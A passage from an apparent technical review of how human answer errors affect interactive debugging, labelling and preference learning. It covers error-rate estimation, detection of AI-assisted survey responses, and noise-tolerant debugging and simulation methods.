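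With two people per condition, these results are only suggestive. The helpers also knew where the fault was, as software would not, so they could step in when someone looked in the wrong place. But a designer can apply the lesson about timing without knowing the answer, by putting the relevant definition or earlier answer next to each question instead of in a manual.

People also need a reason to make the effort. The Purdue programmers ignored the first written question until the researchers explained that an answer would get them more hints. In *Six Challenges in Supporting End-User Debugging*, Ruthruff and Burnett (2005) make the same point about spreadsheet users, who weigh the work a tool requires against a benefit they may not yet see.

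Extra information in a question can make answers less accurate if it is wrong. *How robots' questions affect the accuracy of the human responses* (Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso, 2009) examines the link between question and answer for robots that ask people for help. *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* describes an experiment that shows how a question can plant a false memory. Interviewers mentioned objects that had not been in a scene and later asked witnesses about them. With a human interviewer, the witnesses' recall was 40% less accurate than that of witnesses who had heard nothing false, but the false details had no effect when a small robot read the same script.

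Software may mislead people. The programmers who judged postconditions were reading text on a screen, and they did worse with a comment that was too loose than with an exact one. If a system's guess needs an independent check, it is safer to hide the guess until the person has answered.

### Choices for a designer

A designer often has to choose between one hard question and several easy ones. If a single mistake spoils the result, a question that people get wrong 30% of the time is about as risky as seven questions that they get wrong 5% of the time. With fewer than seven, the easy questions are safer. If the method still works after one wrong answer, the risk from the seven falls to about 4%. These figures assume that errors are independent. Splitting the hard question helps little if all seven easy ones depend on the same misunderstood term.

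Positive wording is usually the better choice, since a "not" makes statements harder to understand. Rodler and colleagues also suggest favouring queries whose expected answer is "yes". In their first study, students' error rate was more than twice as high for statements that must not follow from the ontology as for statements that must. But someone who tends to say yes will be right whenever "yes" is correct, so these queries can reduce errors without making anyone better at recognising a "no". The prevalence effect could even make people worse at it.

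Such queries also provide less information. An answer that is equally likely to be yes or no provides one bit, while one that is 80% likely to be yes provides 0.72 bits on average. The debugger then needs about 39% more questions, so the session is less likely to include a wrong answer only if the error rate per answer falls by more than 28%.

Wording also determines which mistake people make when they say yes too readily. They will agree that every university member must hold a library card even if some need not, and that a member could be without one even if all must have one. A designer who knows which error is worse can word the question so that a careless "yes" causes the less harmful one. If half of the people get each wording, their shared tendency to agree produces errors in opposite directions, which can partly cancel.

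A "don't know" option is worth including if the method can continue without the answer. In pick, "unsure" leaves every candidate's votes unchanged, and the user can return to the example later. If people are unsure about 10% of the questions and would otherwise guess between two answers, the option prevents errors in 5% of all answers but leaves 10% of the questions unanswered. It doesn't prevent confident mistakes. In the calendar task, 5 people said they were unsure, while 32 chose a faulty expression. In the second ontology study, the 23 students who used the query-based debugger were 93% confident on average, but 6 of them had the wrong diagnosis.

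## Measuring the error rate of your own respondents

Published error rates for people checking programs run from about 1% to 71%, so anyone building a system has to measure the rate among their own respondents. This is easy if some questions have known answers. Otherwise the builder has to infer the rate from how often answers match, which requires more assumptions.

### Gold questions

A gold question is a question with a known answer that the builder mixes in with the real ones. Suppose people get 5 of 100 gold questions wrong. The best estimate of their error rate is 5%, but the 95% interval, the range of true rates that fit this result reasonably well, runs from about 2% to 11%. If a debugger asks 12 questions in a session, the chance of at least one wrong answer could be anywhere from 22% to 75%. With 20 errors in 400 questions, the interval narrows to between 3% and 8%. A perfect score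 on 100 questions doesn't rule out a true error rate of 3%, because people with that rate would get every question right about 5% of the time.

False passes and false alarms need separate counts. If only 10 of the 100 gold items are faulty and people pass 3 of them, the false-pass rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 60%. Adding more faulty items narrows the interval, but people tend to catch a larger share of faults when faults are common, so the measured false-pass rate may be lower than the rate in ordinary work.

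These intervals assume that errors are independent. A hundred answers from five people give less information than a hundred answers from a hundred people, because someone who has misread the instructions will repeat the mistake. The results for each person show whether a few people account for most of the errors.

The answer key may contain errors too. If the key is wrong on 3% of yes-or-no questions and people answer 5% of them wrong, the measured error rate will be 7.7%, because some correct answers won't match the key. When people who do well on other questions all miss the same gold question, the builder should recheck the key before blaming them.

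Gold questions should also look like the real ones. Survey researchers often use trap questions instead, such as an instruction to select "strongly agree". These show whether someone is reading, but a person can read carefully and still misjudge a program's output. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* cites evidence that trap questions also make people deliberate more, which could affect their performance on cognitive tasks, although other research found no effect on answers to rating scales. If people recognise gold questions and take extra care over them, the measured error rate will be too low.

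### Asking the same person twice

Asking a person the same question twice makes it possible to estimate their error rate without an answer key. If they slip with probability $e$ each time, independently, their two answers to a yes-or-no question will differ with probability $2e(1-e)$. So if 10% of the repeated answers differ, the person slips about 5% of the time.

This method cannot detect stable errors. Suppose someone answers 100 questions twice. A misconception makes them answer 15 wrong both times, and they slip on 4% of their answers to the other 85. About six or seven pairs of answers will differ, which suggests an error rate of 3.4%, when the true rate is 18.4%.

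Timing also matters, because a person asked again too soon may remember their first answer and repeat it, while a person asked months later may have learned something or changed their mind. Repeated questions are most useful for deciding whether more answers from the same person would help. If the answers rarely change, asking again wastes money, whether or not they are correct.

### From agreement to accuracy

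Comparing different people can expose one person's misconceptions, provided the others don't share them. Suppose two people answer yes-or-no questions, each is right with probability $a$, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

$$A = a^2 + (1-a)^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

Two of the early RLHF papers reported an agreement rate of 73%, which implies that each person is right about 84% of the time. The equation has a second solution, 16%, because two people who are each wrong 84% of the time would agree just as often, and the agreement rate alone cannot rule this out.

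The two people may not be equally accurate. If one is an expert who answers 95% of gold questions correctly, 73% agreement implies that the other is right about 76% of the time.

Shared errors make the estimate too high. If the same misleading questions fool both people, they agree on those questions and are both wrong. Let $s$ be the share of misleading questions, and let $a$ now be the accuracy on the rest. Agreement is then $s + (1-s)(a^2+(1-a)^2)$, but overall accuracy is only $(1-s)a$:

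| Agreement rate | Accuracy if errors are independent | Accuracy if 10% of questions fool both | Accuracy if 20% of questions fool both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 75% | 64% | 51% |
| 73% | 84% | 73% | 63% |
| 80% | 89% | 79% | 68% |
| 90% | 95% | 85% | 75% |

The estimate can be too high even if no question is misleading. Suppose 40% of the questions are so easy that nobody gets them wrong, and errors on the rest are independent. An agreement rate of 73% then means an accuracy of 79%, because the easy questions raise agreement more than accuracy. Real questions nearly always vary in difficulty, so the formula's answer is best treated as an upper limit. For preference labels, the formula also assumes that one response really is better, and if people differ only in taste, there is no accuracy to estimate.

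### Correcting for chance

Two people can agree often without paying attention to the questions. If each flags a random 10% of program outputs as faulty, they will agree on 82% of the outputs. Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two people above agreed on 90% of the outputs, kappa would be 0.44. This is slightly less than the kappa of 0.46 for two people who agree on 73% of preference pairs and choose each side half the time.

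Kappa does not measure accuracy either. Two checkers who are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, have a kappa of 0.81 if half of the outputs are faulty. If only 2% are faulty, their kappa falls to 0.25, because most of each checker's flags are then false alarms that the other doesn't raise. Kappa also counts shared errors as agreement.

### The Dawid-Skene method

With three or more people, a builder can estimate each person's accuracy without knowing any of the correct answers. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. A simplified version assumes that "yes" and "no" are equally common and that each person is equally accurate on both.

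Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each answer the same 20 yes-or-no questions. They all agree on 8. Ann disagrees with the other two on 3, Ben on 4 and Cara on 5.

1. **Guess the answers.** The method starts by treating the majority as right.
2. **Estimate each person's accuracy.** Ann is in the majority on 17 of the 20 questions, so her accuracy is 85%. Ben's is 80% and Cara's 75%.
3. **Reweight the answers.** Where Ann disagrees, either Ann is right and the others are wrong, which has a weight of 0.85 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.0425, or the reverse is true, with a weight of 0.15 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.09. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.09/0.1325, or 68%.
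4. **Repeat.** The method estimates accuracy again, now giving partial credit. Ann earns 0.32 of a correct answer for each of the three questions on which she disagreed. The new accuracies change the weights, and the cycle continues until the numbers settle.

| | First round | Second round | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's accuracy | 85.0% | 82.5% | 88.7% |
| Ben's accuracy | 80.0% | 75.5% | 69.4% |
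| Cara's accuracy | 75.0% | 68.7% | 62.9% |
| Chance that the majority is right where Ann disagrees | 67.9% | 58.9% | 32.8% |

The method's final answers match Ann's on all three questions because Ben and Cara each agree with her more often than with each other, as one would expect if she were the most accurate.

Twenty questions are too few to trust this result. If Ann had agreed with the majority on just one of those three questions, the best-fitting estimate of her error rate would be zero.

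The full method keeps a table for each person, showing how often they give each answer when each possible answer is true. This can separate someone who passes everything from someone who makes both kinds of mistake. Huang and colleagues apply the method to preference labels, where the possible answers are that the first response is better, the second is better, or they are tied. It can identify a person who avoids committing themselves because they report ties when the others' answers point to a clear winner.

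Shared errors can make the method fail. Suppose Ann is right on 90% of questions, while Ben and Cara learned the same wrong rule and both miss the same 30%. Ben and Cara always agree, and Ann agrees with them about 66% of the time. The method would put Ben and Cara's accuracy at 100% and Ann's at 66%. Asking more questions would reduce the statistical uncertainty in these estimates without correcting them.

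The method can also fail if most people are wrong more often than right, because swapping every "yes" and "no" in the inferred answers fits the data equally well. Each repetition improves the fit, but the process may settle on a solution that isn't the best. The method also always assumes that a true answer exists, even for a matter of taste.

Huang and colleagues say their reliability scores account for difficulty, so that people who happen to get ambiguous comparisons are not penalised. Their equations do not seem to support this, because they give each person a single table for all comparisons. Someone who gets mostly hard comparisons will look less reliable than an equally skilled person who gets easy ones. Assigning questions at random reduces this problem, and including some gold questions, with their answers held fixed, helps with most of the other problems.

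### Why confidence is no substitute

Asking respondents how sure they are is easier than measuring their error rate, but it may be a poor substitute. In the first ontology study by Rodler and colleagues, the 29 students were 83% confident on average, but only 34% succeeded. Selecting only the fully confident students would have lowered the success rate further, since two of those nine succeeded (22%), compared with eight of the other 20 (40%). The sample is too small to show that certainty is a bad sign, but there is no reason here to treat it as a good one.

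The students' behavior was somewhat more informative. Those who succeeded took 33 minutes on average and wrote ten test cases, while the others took 26 minutes and wrote eight. The unsuccessful students clicked more because they more often edited, deleted and restored their test cases.

Confidence may still help to compare questions, since students in the later true-or-false exercise were less sure about the harder statements. A builder can check whether confidence predicts accuracy among their own respondents by recording it on gold questions. If people are right on 80% of the answers they call certain, the builder can treat an answer marked "certain" as about 80% likely to be right.

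### Answers that no person wrote

Online workers can now paste a question into a chatbot and submit its reply. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of how often they do so. The study matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users who also worked on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research, to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a submission at least once, it contributed to only 1.0% of submissions. Half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, the form that most queries take.

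The 1.0% excludes the use of other AI services, which about three quarters of the workers used more than once a month. But weekly ChatGPT users probably rely on it more than the average worker does. A language model classified submissions as assisted or not, and its labels agreed with human judgements on a sample of 100 with a kappa of 0.76.

Other studies looked for signs of AI in the answers or in how people entered them. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, flagged people who both copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, used five tests on seven platforms to look for AI agents that complete a whole survey. A Prolific-funded study, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating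 online survey data?* (2026), used Prolific's own detector on responses from 13 survey companies.

| Study | What it counted | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions that ChatGPT contributed to | 1.0% | Not studied |
| Xu and Malkin | People with suspicious pasting or an admission | 8% of 50 | 84% of 49 |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | People who failed at least one AI test | 6% of 200 | 41% of 100 |
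| Prolific-funded study | Responses flagged as probably not human | Under 1% (12 companies combined) | 16% of 400 |

The figures for Prolific conflict less than they seem to. Four people out of 50 is 8%, but the interval runs from 3% to 19%, and the open questions in that survey gave people more reason to use a chatbot. Every study that covered Mechanical Turk found far more suspect answers there, so the choice of platform matters more than any of the checks. The flagged answers in the Prolific-funded study were often poor, which suggests old-fashioned scripts more than chatbots. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that an AI agent could pass survey checks, objected that outsiders cannot test Prolific's detector.

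### How well checks detect AI

A check is useful only if people pass it. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues tried 12 tests on several AI agents and on 211 people whom they watched take the survey in person. More than 16% of the people failed some of the tests, and the agents passed others almost every time. The five that worked included measures of typing speed and rhythm, and instructions in transparent text that only software would read. Together they flagged 2.4% of the people and every agent that worked alone without inside knowledge of the tests. On Prolific, they flagged 6% of respondents. If real people there failed at the same 2.4% rate, about 4% of the respondents would be AI.

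One expert, who knew the tests and could practise on them, built an agent that evaded all four tests it targeted. The agent cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. The tests did less well when a person helped an agent, catching only two thirds of the surveys that one commercial agent completed this way. They may also miss people who ask a chatbot about a single answer. In 40% of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, the worker had exchanged messages with ChatGPT only once.

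Checking the text alone is less reliable. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* that existing detectors did well on answers written entirely by a chatbot, but barely better than chance on agents that imitated a particular person throughout a survey. Their method, which uses patterns such as unusually even answer lengths, caught 27.7% of these agents while wrongly flagging 5% of people. If 1% of respondents were such agents, only about one in 19 flagged respondents would be an agent.

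AI use also distorts the other measurements. Suppose people and a chatbot are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and 40% of workers paste in the same chatbot's answers. Two workers will then agree 73% of the time instead of 68%, and the formula for independent errors will give an accuracy of 84%. The Dawid-Skene method would tend to give higher ratings to workers who share a chatbot, because they agree with one another.

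Gold questions still measure whether the submitted answers are right, but if a chatbot wrote those answers, they measure the chatbot's accuracy instead of the person's. This is a problem when a builder wants a person's independent judgement of an AI system. Still, some people who use AI fail simple questions. In Xu and Malkin's surveys, 67% of suspected AI users passed a multiple-choice reading check, compared with 91% of the others, although the leading chatbots all answered it correctly. The suspected users who failed had perhaps used AI for the written answers and answered the rest without reading carefully.

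Asking people directly whether they used AI takes little effort but catches only some of those who did. In those surveys, nobody on Prolific admitted using AI, while 39% of people on Mechanical Turk did. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific workers to agree not to use AI, the share they suspected of using it fell from 8% to zero, but with 50 people in each group this could be chance. With copy and paste blocked on Mechanical Turk, 29% of responses were still irrelevant or just "yes" or "no" to an open question.

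Tracking workers across many tasks looks more promising, because 5% of the workers in Sehgal and colleagues' study made 64% of the assisted submissions. Without those workers, the rate of assisted submissions would have fallen from 1.0% to 0.4%. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions, so the platform's payment records would not have identified these workers. Where the instructions clearly banned AI, researchers approved all 60 assisted submissions that had a payment decision.

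Screening can also remove genuine respondents. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, compared three ways of removing bogus respondents from a Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 US adults: trap questions, a commercial screening system, and matching names to voter records. Removing bogus respondents generally improved the data, but none of the methods was reliable on its own, and matching to voter records increased error by excluding genuine respondents. A builder should therefore run any screen on people known to be genuine before using it to reject answers.

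## Methods that tolerate wrong answers, and how to test them

A builder who knows roughly how often people answer wrongly can design a method to allow for it. The simplest way is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. Methods that treat each answer as evidence rather than as final usually need fewer questions, and they can recover from a wrong answer later in the session.

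### Asking more than once

If people err independently on 10% of questions, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time and a majority of five 0.9%. In a debugging session of 12 questions, the chance of at least one wrong verdict falls from 72% with one person to 29% with three and 10% with five. But five people must give 60 answers in total, mostly to questions on which the first two already agreed. Asking two people and bringing in a third only when they disagree gives the same verdicts as always asking three, with an average of 2.18 answers per question.

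Voting does little to correct errors that many people share. Suppose the average error rate is still 10%, but 80% of people get a tenth of the questions wrong, and people miss only 2.2% of the rest. A majority of three is then wrong 9.1% of the time. With five voters the rate rises to 9.4%, and with a very large number it returns to 10%, because the majority gets every misleading question wrong and every other question right. Rewording the question, or asking about a concrete case, is more likely to expose such an error than adding another voter.

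### Replacing elimination with probability

In the earlier ontology example, axiom 4 was at fault, but one wrong answer about John's library card made the debugger permanently rule out axiom 4 and identify axiom 3 as the fault.

A Bayesian debugger instead gives each axiom a probability of being at fault. Suppose all four start at 25% and people err 10% of the time. After every answer, the debugger multiplies an axiom's probability by 0.9 if the answer would be correct with that axiom at fault, and by 0.1 if it would be wrong. It then rescales the four probabilities to add up to 100%. The first answer leaves axiom 4 with 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 and each of the others with 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. The total is 0.7, so axiom 4 drops to 0.025/0.7, or 3.6%.

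| Answer | Axiom 1 | Axiom 2 | Axiom 3 | Axiom 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Must John be a card holder? "No" (wrong) | 32.1% | 32.1% | 32.1% | 3.6% |
| Must John be a member? "Yes" | 8.3% | 8.3% | 75% | 8.3% |
| Must John be a card holder? "Yes" | 5% | 5% | 45% | 45% |
| Must John be a card holder? "Yes" | 1.1% | 1.1% | 9.8% | 88% |

After two answers, the Bayesian debugger also rates axiom 3 most likely, but only at 75%, so with a threshold of 95% it keeps asking questions. Two repeats of the card question, both answered "yes", raise axiom 4 to 88%. A third "yes" raises it to 98.5%, and the debugger reports the right fault.

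This works only if the debugger may repeat a question, which the usual definition of a query does not allow. The debugger can choose the question that would provide the most information on average. After the first two answers, asking about membership again would provide an average of 0.31 bits, and asking about the card again would provide 0.18, so the debugger would check membership again before returning to the card. This takes one extra question but leads to the same diagnosis.

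The calculation also needs an error rate. Setting it too low is dangerous because the debugger can stop too early. If the designer had assumed 1% instead of 10%, the debugger would have given axiom 3 a probability of 97% after the first two answers, then stopped and reported it. Setting the rate too high mostly adds unnecessary questions.

Repeating a question helps if the person's first answer was a slip, but someone who believes that students without a physical card aren't card holders will say "no" every time. Two more "no" answers would put axiom 3 at 82% and axiom 4 at 0.1%, because the debugger treats each answer as independent evidence. A designer can guard against this by asking someone else the second time, or by giving a person's second answer less weight than their first.

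### How many questions errors cost

Mathematicians call the problem of searching with unreliable answers the Rényi–Ulam game, after Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam. One player thinks of a number from one to a million, and the other tries to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. Twenty questions are enough if every answer is true, and Andrzej Pelc proved in 1987 that 25 are enough if the first player may lie once.

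A counting argument shows why fewer than 25 won't do. With $n$ questions, each number can produce $n+1$ different records of answers: one without a lie, and one for each question on which the lie could fall. No record may fit two numbers, and there are only $2^n$ possible records, so for $N$ numbers

$$N(n+1) \le 2^n$$

For a million numbers, the smallest $n$ that satisfies this is 25. A well-planned search thus handles a single lie with far fewer questions than repeating each question until two answers match, which would take up to 41. For a program with 1,000 steps, the same formula gives 14 questions, compared with 10 when every answer is true. A debugger may need more than 14, because players of the game can ask about any set of numbers, while a debugger can usually ask only whether a particular step went wrong.

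People don't promise to err at most once. If each answer is wrong with probability $e$, independently, information theory limits what an answer can contribute to

$$1 - H(e), \qquad H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

bits. At 10% error the limit is about 0.53 bits, so a search that must almost always succeed needs nearly twice as many questions as one with perfect answers:

| Error rate | Bits per answer | Questions needed to search 1,000 steps |
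|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 14 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 19 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 36 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 84 |

These are theoretical minimums, but they show how wasteful voting can be. With a 10% error rate, taking a majority vote of five people at each of ten steps requires 50 answers and still fails 8% of the time.

When each answer provides little information, a builder should look for an easier question rather than ask more questions. The programmers who judged postconditions accepted 74% of the correct ones and 51% of the incorrect ones. If half of the postconditions are correct, each verdict provides about 0.04 bits of information, so it would take about 25 independent verdicts to provide as much as one reliable answer.

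### Tools that keep every suspect in play

Some debugging tools allow for wrong answers without calculating probabilities. *Interactive, Visual Fault Localization Support for End-User Programmers* (Ruthruff, Prabhakararao and colleagues, 2004) describes one for spreadsheets. As in the gradebook and payroll experiment, users' ticks and X-marks determine how strongly the tool shades each cell. An older technique, program dicing, clears everything that contributed to a value marked correct, so one mistaken tick can remove the faulty cell from the list of suspects.

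The spreadsheet technique, called "blocking", weakens suspicion without removing it. If a tick lies between a cell and an X further along the chain of formulas, the tick blocks that X from counting fully against the cell. For a cell that at least one X still reaches, the score is

$$\max(1,\; 2x - c)$$

where $x$ is the number of X-marks that reach it and $c$ the number of ticks. It takes two ticks to offset one X, and no number of ticks can bring the score below 1. If ticks block every X, the cell still keeps the palest shade, "very low".

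Ruthruff and colleagues watched five business students use the tool while thinking aloud. The students placed 241 ticks, of which 11 were wrong, and 15 X-marks, all of them right. Four of the wrong ticks affected the shading and set back three students. One student ticked a faulty cell and later put an X on the total that depended on it. The tick had made the faulty cell as pale as the correct ones around it, and the student searched for more than six minutes before finding the fault. Another student did nothing for nearly seven minutes. Ruthruff and colleagues concluded that the minimum shade was not enough protection. It keeps the faulty cell marked as a possible fault but gives the user no reason to look there first.

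The later experiment with the gradebook and payroll sheets lets us compare three techniques. Ruthruff and colleagues scored each one by subtracting the average shade of the correct cells from that of the faulty cells, on a five-level scale. In gradebook sessions with at least one mistaken mark, counting ticks and X-marks scored −0.11 by the end, while blocking scored 0.58. A third technique, which uses only a cell's own mark and the cells that directly use its value, scored 0.59. On the payroll sheet, the third technique scored highest at 1.16, compared with 0.70 for counting and 0.67 for blocking, although that difference could be due to chance. It also needs the least computation, so tolerating mistakes need not make a tool slower.

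Many other tools rank suspects with the Ochiai coefficient, which gives a cell the score

$$\frac{w}{\sqrt{W\,(w+c)}}$$

Here $W$ is the number of values marked wrong, $w$ is how many of those depend on the cell, and $c$ is how many values marked correct depend on it. Hofer and Wotawa (2015), in *Fault Localization in the Light of Faulty User Input*, examined how mistaken marks affect this ranking. In their example, a user of a wage sheet marks two values correct and two wrong. Two cells contribute to both wrong values and to neither correct one, so they share first place with a score of 1. If the user had mistakenly marked either wrong value correct, both cells' scores would have dropped to 0.71, and the cell that displays the other wrong value would have ranked first, although its formula may be correct.

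Hofer and Wotawa then added wrong marks to 218 faulty spreadsheets. One wrong mark doubled the effort of finding the fault in 8.2% of cases, and two doubled it in 18.6%. In 38.5% of cases with one wrong mark, the effort rose by no more than half. This kind of ranking can therefore often tolerate a single error, which can cause a debugger that eliminates suspects to fail.

How often users would make such mistakes is less certain. Hofer and Wotawa put the chance of at least one mistake in ten judgements at 26% to 40%, assuming an error rate of 3% to 5%, which comes from research on people writing formulas. In the studies of people judging spreadsheet values, 5% to 23% of judgements were wrong, which would make the chance between 40% and 93%.

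### Finding the wrong answers afterwards

A tool can also collect answers first and look for the doubtful ones later. Guo and colleagues did this by comparing the verdicts on similar tests. Their method needs many tests, though, and some other methods have only about 20 answers to work with.

Böhme, Geethal and Pham introduced LEARN2FIX in *Human-In-The-Loop Automatic Program Repair* (2019). It starts from one input on which a program fails, generates variations of it, and asks the person who reported the bug whether the program handles them correctly. It uses the answers to train an automatic oracle, a small decision tree that labels further tests as passing or failing. The tool can then use the labelled tests to repair the program. Failing tests are rare and contain most of the information about the bug, so LEARN2FIX tries to send the person tests that are likely to fail. This saves effort,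 but it leaves the tool with few labels from the person, so each wrong one does more damage.

*Isolating Noisy Labelled Test Cases in Human-in-the-Loop Oracle Learning* (Kapugama, 2025) presents ISONOISE, a method for finding wrong labels in such a small set. It works only for programs with numeric inputs.

1. **Score each test.** ISONOISE removes the test from the set and creates a slightly altered copy. The existing oracle labels the copy, and ISONOISE trains a new decision tree on the remaining tests plus the copy. If the new tree disagrees with the person's label for the original test, the test gets one point. ISONOISE does this 20 times for each test.
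2. **Separate the suspects.** Tests with more than 15 points become suspects. The first failing test is exempt, because the whole process starts from the assumption that it really fails.
3. **Train an intermediate oracle.** This one uses only the tests that are not under suspicion.
4. **Ask again.** Starting with the highest score, ISONOISE asks the person to relabel a suspect if the intermediate oracle predicts that it fails or disagrees with the person's first label.
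5. **Correct and restart.** If the new label differs from the old one, ISONOISE corrects it, retrains the main oracle and begins again. It stops when a full pass finds no more wrong labels.

Kapugama tested this on 552 faulty C programs, with 30 runs for each. Instead of a person, software supplied the labels by comparing each faulty program with a correct version, then reversed 5%, 10% or 20% of them at random (one, two or four out of 20 labels). For most programs, ISONOISE identified more than 67% of the wrong labels and needed only slightly more relabelling questions than there were wrong labels. It was better at finding false passes (a median of over 70%) than false alarms (over 60%). Finding false passes is useful for repair because some repair tools look for faults in lines that only failing tests run, and a false pass can make them miss the faulty line.

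The results weaken as errors become more common, since the wrong labels start to form a pattern of their own. Kapugama also mentions a 30% error level when discussing the results but not when describing the experiment, so it is unclear how high the tested rates went. Finding 67% of four wrong labels would still leave one or two in the set. Kapugama did not measure how much the corrections improved the oracle or the repairs.

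A bigger problem is that the simulated person always answered the relabelling questions correctly. Kapugama suggests that the same person could relabel the tests, because people look more closely when they see a test twice. A second look may catch slips, but a person who misunderstands what the program should do will give the same wrong label again. If half of the errors were misunderstandings, and ISONOISE selected them as often as the others, it would correct only about a third of the wrong labels instead of two thirds.

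### Testing a method with simulated people

Few builders can test every version of a method on real people, so simulation is the practical way to compare designs. Builders usually simulate a person who knows the right answer and always gives it. Adding errors takes only a few lines of code, but the kind of error matters as much as the error rate.

The simplest approach is to reverse a fixed share of answers at random. An and Yoo (2021) did this in *FDG* for a tool that chooses which automatically generated tests a programmer should judge, then uses the verdicts to rank suspect parts of the program. Of 349 real faults, the tool initially ranked 68 among its top ten suspects, and 147 after ten tests were judged with perfect verdicts. They then reversed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the verdicts. Results worsened as errors increased, but at 30% the ranking still improved as the simulated programmer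 judged more tests. They consider 30% a realistic test because another study found that a qualified crowd could classify such assertions with over 69% accuracy.

An and Yoo attribute this resilience to later correct verdicts, which make up for earlier wrong ones. Random reversals make such recovery more likely because they fall on unrelated tests. But a programmer who doesn't realise that an output is wrong may mark every test with a similar output as passing, leaving no later verdict to correct the mistake. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the method tolerates careless programmers than that it tolerates mistaken ones.

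A more realistic simulation makes errors depend on the question. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark for systems that learn a task from a teacher's choices between two short clips of their behaviour. Earlier researchers had simulated a teacher who always chose the better clip. Lee and colleagues added five imperfect ones:

| Teacher | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always chooses the clip with the higher true score |
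| Mistake | Does the same, but reverses 10% of the choices at random |
| Stochastic | Errs more often when the two scores are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |
| Skip | Declines to choose if neither clip shows the desired behaviour |
| Equal | Calls the clips equally good if their scores are similar |

The stochastic teacher follows the same formula as a reward model. It chooses the better clip 62% of the time when that clip leads by half a point, and 95% of the time when it leads by three points. The myopic teacher gives a moment ten steps before the end about 35% as much weight as the final moment. Its errors are systematic: if it misjudges a pair of clips, it gives the same wrong answer every time it sees that pair.

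Lee and colleagues tested two leading algorithms of the time on four simulated robot tasks. Both learned fairly efficiently from the oracle, skip and equal teachers, but often did poorly with the mistake and stochastic teachers. An algorithm that did well with a perfect teacher could therefore fail when one label in ten was wrong. Label smoothing, a common technique that keeps a model from becoming fully confident in any label, did not help.

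The results also support letting people decline to choose. On the harder task of making a four-legged robot walk, the skip and equal teachers were more useful than the oracle, which always had to pick a winner. Lee and colleagues changed only one aspect of the teacher at a time, so they did not test a teacher that is both short-sighted and careless, although the benchmark can simulate one.

None of these tests includes a person who makes random errors but repeats them when asked the same question again. A builder can add one by deciding in advance which questions the simulated person gets wrong and keeping those answers fixed. If a method asks the same person three times and takes the majority answer, a 10% error rate makes the majority wrong 2.8% of the time when the errors are independent and 10% of the time when they are fixed. To simulate a shared misconception, the builder can give every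 simulated person the same fixed errors. It is also worth setting separate error rates for faulty and correct items, since people rarely pass faulty items at the same rate as they flag correct ones.

### Simulated and real users of Enlighten

Few researchers have tested the same debugging tool with both simulated mistakes and real people. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2018) did so in *Enlightened Debugging* with Enlighten, a tool for Java programs. Enlighten picks a suspicious call to a method, a named piece of code, and shows the developer its inputs and outputs. The developer marks individual values as right or wrong, and Enlighten updates its ranking of suspicious code and shows another call. Each output the developer approves counts as an extra passing test, with ten times the weight of a passing test in the original collection.

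With a simulated developer who never erred, Enlighten found 23 of 27 real faults within ten questions. It did the same for more than 96% of 1,780 artificial faults, most of which took just one question. Li and colleagues then made the simulated developer approve a share of the wrong values:

| Wrong values approved | Extra questions needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 6% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 20% | 29% |
| 30% | 43% |

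Even at a 30% error rate, Enlighten found the fault more than 99.8% of the time. This figure presumably excludes the faults it missed even with perfect answers, since those made up 1% of the artificial faults.

The experiment covers only false passes. Li and colleagues left false alarms for later work because they thought them less likely, but a false alarm affects Enlighten's search far more. When a developer rejects an output, the tool searches only the call that produced it and the calls beneath that one. If the output was correct, the fault may lie outside that area. An approval only makes the tool treat the code behind the output as less suspicious, and the search can return to that code later. Developers must also say whether the fault is in the method on the screen, and a "no" reduces the suspicion of that method's own code to zero. A developer who overlooks the fault there could send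 the search elsewhere, and the simulation did not test this either.

In the user study, 24 graduate students with at least three years of programming experience each looked for one fault with Enlighten and another with their usual methods. On the easier pair of faults, everyone succeeded with both approaches, but took an average of 9.4 minutes with Enlighten and 15.5 with their usual methods. On the harder pair, all 12 students succeeded with Enlighten, compared with 58% with their usual methods. The students could ask what a piece of code was meant to do, which probably prevented some mistakes.

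The students needed 67% more questions on average than a perfect oracle would have, a larger increase than the simulation produced with 30% error, even though 71% of them needed no extra questions. If the 67% is an average over students, the other seven averaged more than three times as many questions as the oracle. The simulation spread errors evenly, while in the real study a few people accounted for all the extra questions. Some of them may have marked correct values as wrong or failed to recognise the fault. The study used only four faults, so the exact figures could easily change, but a builder should report results for the worst-affected users as well as the average.

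### Discounting a tool's score

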